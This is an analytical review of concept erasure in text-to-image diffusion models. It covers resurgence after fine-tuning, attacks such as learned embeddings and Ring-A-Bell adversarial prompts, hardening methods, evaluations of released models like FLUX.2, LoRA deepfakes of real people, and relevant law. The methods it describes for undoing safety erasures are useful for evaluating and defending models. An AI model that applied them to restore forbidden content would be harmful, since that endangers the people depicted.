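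Results were similar for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9% in the model erased with ESD, and from 0.2% to 0.4% in the one erased with UCE. Unsafe content rose from 15.5% to 78.0% after erasure with ESD. Iron Man did not return after erasure with either method.

The fine-tuning pictures are portraits of other celebrities, which are closely related to the erased ones, although the paper calls them "seemingly unrelated". These experiments therefore don't show that training on a dog would bring back an erased actor. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) cites some evidence on more distant training: George and colleagues found that fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased ones for every method they examined.

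Small weight updates can be enough to bring back an erased concept. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, Suriyakumar and colleagues found recognition rates of 12% after a very short training run and 16% after training on only a fifth of the pictures. For ESD, the problem also grew sharply with the number of concepts erased together, while the other six methods showed no such trend.

An erased concept can even appear when the prompt asks for something else. In one example, a model from which MACE had erased automobiles was fine-tuned and then produced a car for the prompt "a photo of an airplane". Suriyakumar and colleagues call this incidental resurgence. It was rare, occurring in at most 0.8% of 2,000 prompts for SDD and 0.4% for MACE and UCE. It never happened with EraseDiff, Scissorhands or SalUn, although with those methods direct prompts almost always brought the erased objects back.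 The count covers images that showed an erased object after fine-tuning but not before. Without a count of images that showed one before but not after, it is hard to know how many of these cases were due to chance.

### Why a concept can return

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler model, in which a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. They represent the erased concept by a set of directions $\mathcal C$ and assume that erasure has set $W$ to zero along them. They then prove a lower limit for the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls within those directions:

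$$\|P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t\|\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where

- $P_{\mathcal C}$ keeps only the part along the erased directions;
- $\gamma$ measures the overlap between these directions and those in which the fine-tuning data change the model;
- $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the noise level, so the limit is highest early in generation.

If $\gamma$ is not zero, training changes the weights that erasure had set to zero. A second bound indicates that these changes can be large even when the gradient is small, if the fine-tuning images vary little along the erased directions. The loss is then nearly flat, so the weights move further before the loss limits them. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

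A calculation with one direction suggests that this conclusion goes too far. Let $w$ be the weight along an erased direction and $\lambda$ the variance of the fine-tuning images along it. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_t}{\partial w}=2\Big[w\,(\bar\alpha_t\lambda+1-\bar\alpha_t)-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big]$$

At $w=0$ it equals $-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, whatever the images are, so the weight changes even with no overlap at all. But a changed weight need not restore the concept. Training moves $w$ towards

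$$w^*=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\bar\alpha_t\lambda+1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

With $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, this is 0.71 if the fine-tuning images vary along the direction with $\lambda=1$, and 1.41 if they don't vary along it. At 1.41, the model treats everything along that direction as noise and removes it, which is the opposite of drawing the concept. The analysis therefore shows that later training changes what the model does along erased directions, but it doesn't show that the concept comes back. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that the analysis covers only linear models.

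A less formal explanation fits the experiments better. Erasing 100 celebrities with ESD probably weakens abilities that the model uses to draw all celebrities. Training on ten others encourages the model to recover those abilities, which also helps it draw the erased celebrities. This would explain why resurgence after ESD grew with the number of concepts erased. UCE instead replaces the keys and values that a particular name produces, and pictures of other people contain little information about how to restore them. Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly suspect that UCE is durable because it maps the name directly to a general concept such as "a person".

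### Why some erasures last longer

Aladawi and colleagues tested whether the durability of an erasure depends on which layers it changes. They erased golf balls and Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the models in ten stages, starting with concepts close to the erased one and moving to more distant ones. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and its CLIP score was nearly back to the original.

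| Method | Van Gogh | Golf ball |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Revived at stage 6 | Revived at stage 1 |
| ESD-x | Not revived | Revived at stage 4 |
| UCE | Not revived | Erasure failed |
| Receler | Not revived | Not revived |

Erasure with ESD-x, which edits only the cross-attention layers, lasted longer than erasure with ESD-u, which edits the other layers. Aladawi and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights as ESD-u and so easily reverses its changes. They think the style stayed erased longer than the object because a style depends on many parts of the network, but this is only a suggestion because they tested one style and one object.

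Editing cross-attention doesn't guarantee that erasure lasts, either. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that those layers mattered most for ESD's durability, and that editing all the weights helped only marginally more. Yet the ESD models in their main experiments, which apparently had edits mainly in cross-attention, lost almost all of the celebrity erasure.

In Lu and colleagues' tests, learned embeddings recovered the erased targets in 66% of images for ESD-x and 32% for ESD-u. UCE did worst of all, at 71%. But its celebrity erasure survived fine-tuning almost intact, so how much knowledge an erased model retains does not predict how well the erasure survives later training.

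Li and colleagues' method, CeFlune, selects the layers that respond most distinctively to a concept and fine-tunes only those. On average, the five attacks succeeded least often against CeFlune. Li and colleagues then trained erased models on pictures in Van Gogh's style, a harsher test than training on other images. The share of generated images without the style fell from 99% to zero for CeFlune and from 92% to 72.5% for AdvUnlearn. For ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune (which removes selected weights), it ended between 1.5% and 18.5%.

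AdvUnlearn's lead may depend on the test. The method edits the text encoder, but Li and colleagues trained new adapters only in the U-Net, so the edit stayed intact. UCE's poor result here doesn't contradict its good one with celebrities, because pictures of the target supply the information that pictures of other people lack.

### Hardening an erased model

Aladawi and colleagues propose a defence that a developer can add after ESD, UCE or Receler. Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU) records the inputs $r$ that each layer receives for a few concepts similar to the target. It then continues training, but restricts every weight change $\Delta W$ so that, approximately,

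$$\Delta W\,r=0$$

The outputs for similar concepts stay nearly the same while the rest of the network moves further from the target. SPEED uses the same null-space idea but calculates the edit directly. PGU takes about six minutes, compared with about two hours for Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence that simulates later fine-tuning during erasure. Meta-Unlearning makes related harmless concepts break down if someone tries to restore the target, but it can't distinguish such an attempt from legitimate training.

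After PGU, Van Gogh's style no longer counted as revived in the ESD-u model, and its peak recognition fell from 71.4% to 28.6%. That is only just below the 30% threshold, so the paper's phrase "complete protection" overstates the result. Golf balls returned at stage 4 instead of stage 1. PGU worked best here when the similar concepts were things that look like golf balls, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls. With other sports balls, golf balls returned at stage 2. PGU did not delay their return after ESD-x, and it did not fix UCE's failed erasure, where recognition was 80% from the start.

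The paper also claims that PGU prevents later fine-tuning from undoing the erasure. Its golf-ball results contradict this, and the method gives no reason to expect it, because the restriction applies only while the developer runs PGU. A user who later trains the released model can change the weights in any direction. The paper compares PGU with models that had no further training, so some of the benefit for ESD may come from erasing for longer.

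### Erasing one concept after another

A later erasure is also a weight change, so it can disturb an earlier one. The worked example for UCE shows how. There, the first erasure changed the output for $e=(1,0)$ from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, with $u=(0,1)$ preserved. Suppose the developer later erases the related concept $n=(0.8,0.6)$, gives it the new output $(0.6,0.8)$, and again preserves only $u$. The first edit had left the output for $n$ at $(0,1.4)$, so the second has to move it by $(0.6,-0.6)$. Every other embedding moves in the same direction, by its share $s$. For $e$ this share is 1.25, which gives

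$$W''e=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}+1.25\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75\\0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for $e$ is now three quarters of the way back to its original value, even though the developer was trying to erase more.

The second edit can include $e$ on its preserve list, with the erased output as the value to keep. The output for $e$ then moves only 24% of the way back, but the second erasure goes only half as far as intended, and $u$ shifts too. As before, using only two dimensions exaggerates the conflict.

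Fine-tuning has the same problem. The 14 successive ESD runs by Sun and colleagues nearly ruined the model, and HyperErase lost its early erasures. Erasing all the concepts together avoids the problem of order but can be less effective. With CeFlune, Li and colleagues removed five concepts at an average rate of 83.9% in one joint run, compared with 96.2% when they erased each from its own copy of the model. For nudity, the rates were 65% and 94%. Suriyakumar and colleagues could not erase more than one fictional character without badly damaging the others.

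A developer who receives a new removal request can add an edit to the current model or start again from the base model with the full list of targets. Starting again is usually safer when the edit is a fast calculated one. In either case, the developer should repeat the tests for every earlier target, because testing only the newest would not reveal that an old one had returned.

### What "permanent" means

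Prasad and colleagues rate weight changes as permanent and the other three kinds of intervention as transient. This is correct in one sense, because an erasure stored in the model's weights applies to every request without anyone switching it on, and it remains after the program restarts or someone copies the file.

But the weights can still change. Removing a separate adapter undoes its erasure, and even an edit to the base weights lasts only until a later update affects it. That update may be a routine improvement by the developer, a user's fine-tuning on harmless pictures, or another erasure. Someone may also restore a concept on purpose, which is not always misuse. Li and colleagues point out that this can be useful when the reason for the erasure no longer applies, for example if an artist later licensed a style.

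A claim that an erasure is permanent is supported only for the later changes that someone has tested. UCE's removal of 100 celebrities lasted through further training on pictures of ten other celebrities. UCE only partly removed Van Gogh's style, and training on pictures in that style brought it back.

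## Using concept erasure as a safeguard in a released model

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot know how people will train it later, so it cannot test every change that might undo an erasure. It may still want to erase sexual or violent content before release, because few other safeguards stay with the weights after people download them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the erasure removes before any further training and how well the alternatives work.

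### Thirteen methods on one model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 ways of removing nudity, violence and horror from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nine change or extend the model. The other four act during generation and leave it alone. One of these is a negative prompt $n$, such as "nudity, violence", which takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

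$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,n)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,n)\big]$$

When the scale $s$ is above 1, every step moves the image away from what the model would draw for $n$. The other three are SLD at different strengths.

The test used 5,637 prompts from four collections, including I2P and a set of posts from the message board 4chan, and these produced 8,015 images. Three people labelled each of the base model's images, and 42% showed at least one of the three themes. For the comparison, Chen and colleagues used a detector, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a picture, because it agreed well with the human labels. If the detector flags $N_0$ images from the base model and $N$ after the erasure, the score is $(N_0-N)/N_0$, the share of flagged images removed. Chen and colleagues also tried prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that needs no access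 to the weights and searches for wording that gets past an erasure.

| Method | Removed, ordinary test | Removed, Ring-A-Bell | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, maximum strength | 91.8% | 96.1% | none |
| Negative prompt | 71.7% | 34.3% | none |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 94.0% | 10 hours |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 55.9% | 8 minutes |
| SLD, medium strength | 58.4% | 32.0% | none |
| MACE | 33.5% | 85.0% | 1 minute |
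| Concept Ablation | 29.0% | 22.2% | 2 minutes |
| UCE | 26.1% | 45.6% | 2 minutes |
| SPM | 5.5% | 5.8% | 2.5 hours |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 24.4% | 7 minutes |

The two columns of results are not directly comparable. In the ordinary test, each method had to remove all three themes at once, described by 14 keywords from "nudity" to "exposed bone". The Ring-A-Bell test used a separate edited model for each theme.

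This difference explains ESD's poor score. When Chen and colleagues gave ESD-u only the word "nudity", it removed 72% of the nudity on I2P, while a version for horror removed 7%. They used the settings recommended by each method's developers, which they suspect don't carry over well from one theme to another. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well methods work on themes they were not tuned for. Horror was the hardest theme for most fine-tuning methods, probably because it depends more on mood than on particular objects. MACE produced about 15% more horror images on I2P than the base model. Since "distorted face" was one of the horror keywords, the detector may have counted some badly drawn people as horror.

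In Chen and colleagues' results, SLD at maximum strength scored higher than AdvUnlearn for robustness against Ring-A-Bell, although they describe AdvUnlearn as the most robust method. AdvUnlearn was the most robust of the methods that change the weights.

More training data helped some methods and made no difference to others. With 20, 200 and 1,000 pictures, SalUn removed 25%, 81% and 97% of the nudity on I2P, while MACE stayed at about 65%. The largest set also made SalUn worse at harmless images, raising its FID on 10,000 ordinary captions to 23.7, from 17.9 with 20 pictures. For methods that need only text, a long list of keywords worked about as well as a short one.

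After erasing all three themes, MACE did the most damage to harmless images, with an FID of 51 and a CLIP score of 16.4, compared with 17.8 and 24.7 for ESD-u. ESD-u had the best FID of all, as expected for a model that still behaved almost the same on unsafe prompts. When SalUn erased nudity, it suppressed bare feet, armpits and bellies slightly more than breasts, genitals and buttocks. Chen and colleagues think it learned to associate the whole body with nudity from the explicit pictures used in its training.

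### What each safeguard does once users hold the weights

SLD had the best results in this comparison and needs no training, but Chen and colleagues consider it unsuitable for open-source releases because users can switch it off.

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Users hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Applies to every request | Remains, but users can train the model on what the filter removed |
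| Concept erasure | Applies to every request | Remains until someone works around it or trains the model further |
| Guidance during generation | Applies to every request, at a strength the developer can change | Users can switch it off |
| Filters on prompts and outputs | Apply to every request, and the developer can update them | Users can leave them out |

Only the first two survive a release, and filtering the data did badly in Chen and colleagues' test. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Stability AI trained on filtered data, produced only 2% fewer unsafe images than version 1.4, and 4% fewer with nudity. On one set of prompts it produced 50% more violent images. Gandikota and colleagues found a much larger drop of 48% in nude images for version 2.0, but the detectors and most of the prompts differed, and Stability AI had loosened the filter for 2.1. Versions 1 and 2 also use different text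 encoders, so neither comparison isolates the effect of filtering. A stricter filter could do better, though it would still have to detect unwanted pictures among billions.

Prompt filters miss many unsafe images because harmless wording can produce them. On I2P, 41% of the images were unsafe, although fewer than 2% of the prompts scored 0.5 or more on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. A filter that blocked only prompts scoring at least 0.5 would have let nearly all of I2P through. Conversely, all 500 prompts from 4chan scored above 0.8, yet only 23% of their images were unsafe. Chen and colleagues conclude that concept erasure is essential, but their data don't establish this because they did not test a filter on finished images as a safeguard, and such a filter doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. Image filters also make mistakes. NudeNet's results for nudity matched the human labels on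 82% of images.

A company that hosts its own model can combine these measures. Suppose an erased model still produces a forbidden image for a share $a$ of the prompts that ask for one, and an output filter misses a share $b$ of those images. If the two fail independently, the share that reaches users is

$$a\,b=0.05\times0.1=0.005$$

for $a=5\%$ and $b=10\%$, or one prompt in 200. If they tend to fail on the same pictures, for example drawings, the share can be as high as 5%. It is also 5% for anyone who has the weights and leaves out the filter.

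Hosting also blocks some attacks that work against erased models, because users can't load a learned embedding or train the weights unless the service allows it. Erasure is therefore a second line of defence for a hosted model with good filters, and its side effects may outweigh the benefit. It may be the main defence when the weights are published.

### What developers do before release

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, the model card for its 32-billion-weight open model, gives the most detailed account. It lists filtered training data, followed by several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress "certain concepts in the trained model", namely child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The fine-tuning has the same purpose as concept erasure, although the company doesn't name the method. It also covers image editing, where a user uploads a photograph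 of a clothed person and asks the model to undress them, whereas most academic tests of erasure use only text prompts.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that the company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack five FLUX.2 models with about 3,800 prompts in total. Some prompts asked for forbidden images directly, while others hid the request in scrambled spelling or assembled an image from individually harmless parts. In the editing tests, testers tried to get the models to undress people, make them look younger or merge several people into one scene. Human labellers judged the results.

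The company reports that the fine-tuning reduced "vulnerabilities" by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, and that the released models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open models. These are large improvements, measured by people using a realistic set of attacks, but both figures are relative. If an earlier version had failed on half the prompts, a 77% reduction would leave failures on 11.5% of them, and a 98% reduction would leave failures on 1%. The published chart also scales every model against the worst one, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so it gives no absolute failure rate. The company reports a general quality rating, but no tests of whether the models lost related concepts or became worse at composition.

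The larger gap is that the evaluation did not test further training. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning or LoRAs. The company expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power an attacker needs. That may be true, but it needs testing, because concepts erased with several academic methods returned after training on harmless pictures.

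The licence for FLUX.2 Dev requires anyone who uses the model to run filters or review images manually, and Black Forest Labs may check known deployers at random. It released the smallest FLUX.2 [klein] models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such condition.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (October 2026) introduces a newer open model with 5.6 billion weights that runs on graphics cards with 8 GB of memory. One of its two versions is a base model intended for fine-tuning, with support for LoRA training from the day of release. According to kv.by's *Немецкая компания Black Forest Labs представила ИИ-модель FLUX 3 Image Klein*, the company said it had tested the model's resistance to misuse and obtained an independent safety assessment. If those tests again left out fine-tuning, they did not cover the base model's intended use.

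Stability AI has disclosed less. In its 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the company mentions filtered training data and unspecified safeguards, and advises deployers to add their own. Ziv and Sharif's detector found nudity in 24% of the images the model generated from explicit prompts.

### Fine-tuning for misuse

The methods that teach a model to depict someone's dog work equally well on people who have not consented. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted publicly shared model variants made to depict real people in *Deepfakes on Demand*. On Civitai, a model-sharing site, they found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. At least 80% were LoRAs. Many descriptions mention as few as 20 training pictures, and one tutorial advertises a training time of 15 minutes on a 24 GB graphics card.

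Looking more closely at Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers identified 2,083 that depict real people, 96% of which depict women. The practice grew quickly after the first FLUX models appeared in August 2024, and by December, 44% of new FLUX LoRAs on Civitai were of real people. Not all of the people depicted were celebrities in the usual sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

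The count doesn't show how many people made sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images and relied on names, tags and descriptions instead. About 15% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had "nude", but Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such words. The count also leaves out variants that people train but don't share.

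Given these figures, erasing a person's name offers a developer little protection, because 20 photographs can teach the model that person's face again. Erasing nudity should help more, since a LoRA trained on ordinary portraits adds only the face. But a user can train a second LoRA on nude pictures and load both, or train a single LoRA on explicit material, as one uploader described doing. Erasure then adds a step for the attacker, and nobody has measured how much work that step takes on FLUX.2.

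Hosting sites can make such variants harder to find. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Civitai committed to removing all models of identifiable people, including those in the study. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the law asks for

From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images made without the subject's consent, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, includes an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. This offence seems to apply more to someone who trains a LoRA to produce such material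 than to the developer of a general model with an imperfect erasure.

Neither measure specifically requires concept erasure. Two older EU laws concern other stages. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the AI Act requires providers to make synthetic images identifiable, for instance with watermarks, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on notices about illegal content. A developer might use erasure to help it comply, together with filters, licence terms and checks on deployers, but a high removal rate on I2P is not evidence that it complies with any of these laws.

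### What a developer can claim after each test

| Test | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Prompts that name the concept or tend to produce it | Such prompts produce it in no more than a stated share of images, with this detector, sampler and number of steps |
| Adversarial prompts | This attack rarely succeeds within the number of attempts made |
| Learned embeddings or uploaded pictures | Users who supply these kinds of input rarely get the concept |
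| Further training on harmless pictures | The erasure survived these particular training runs |
| Further training on pictures of the concept | This method needed a stated number of pictures and steps to restore it |
| Neighbours, composition and unrelated prompts | The tested abilities declined by no more than a stated amount |
| The whole service, with its filters | The service blocks a stated share of forbidden images, which says nothing about the weights alone |

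Black Forest Labs' published evaluation covers the second row and the part of the third about uploaded pictures. It supports the claim that the released FLUX.2 models resisted Cinder's attacks better than competing models did. To support a claim that they resist retraining, the evaluation would also have to cover the fourth and fifth rows.

No test can show that a model is unable to produce something. If a model passes all 2,800 test prompts, its true failure rate for similar prompts could still be about 0.1%, or roughly 1,000 forbidden images per million such requests. Even that limit assumes that users choose prompts at random from the same source as the testers. But people who want a forbidden image keep trying, share prompts that work, and can retrain the model if they have its weights.
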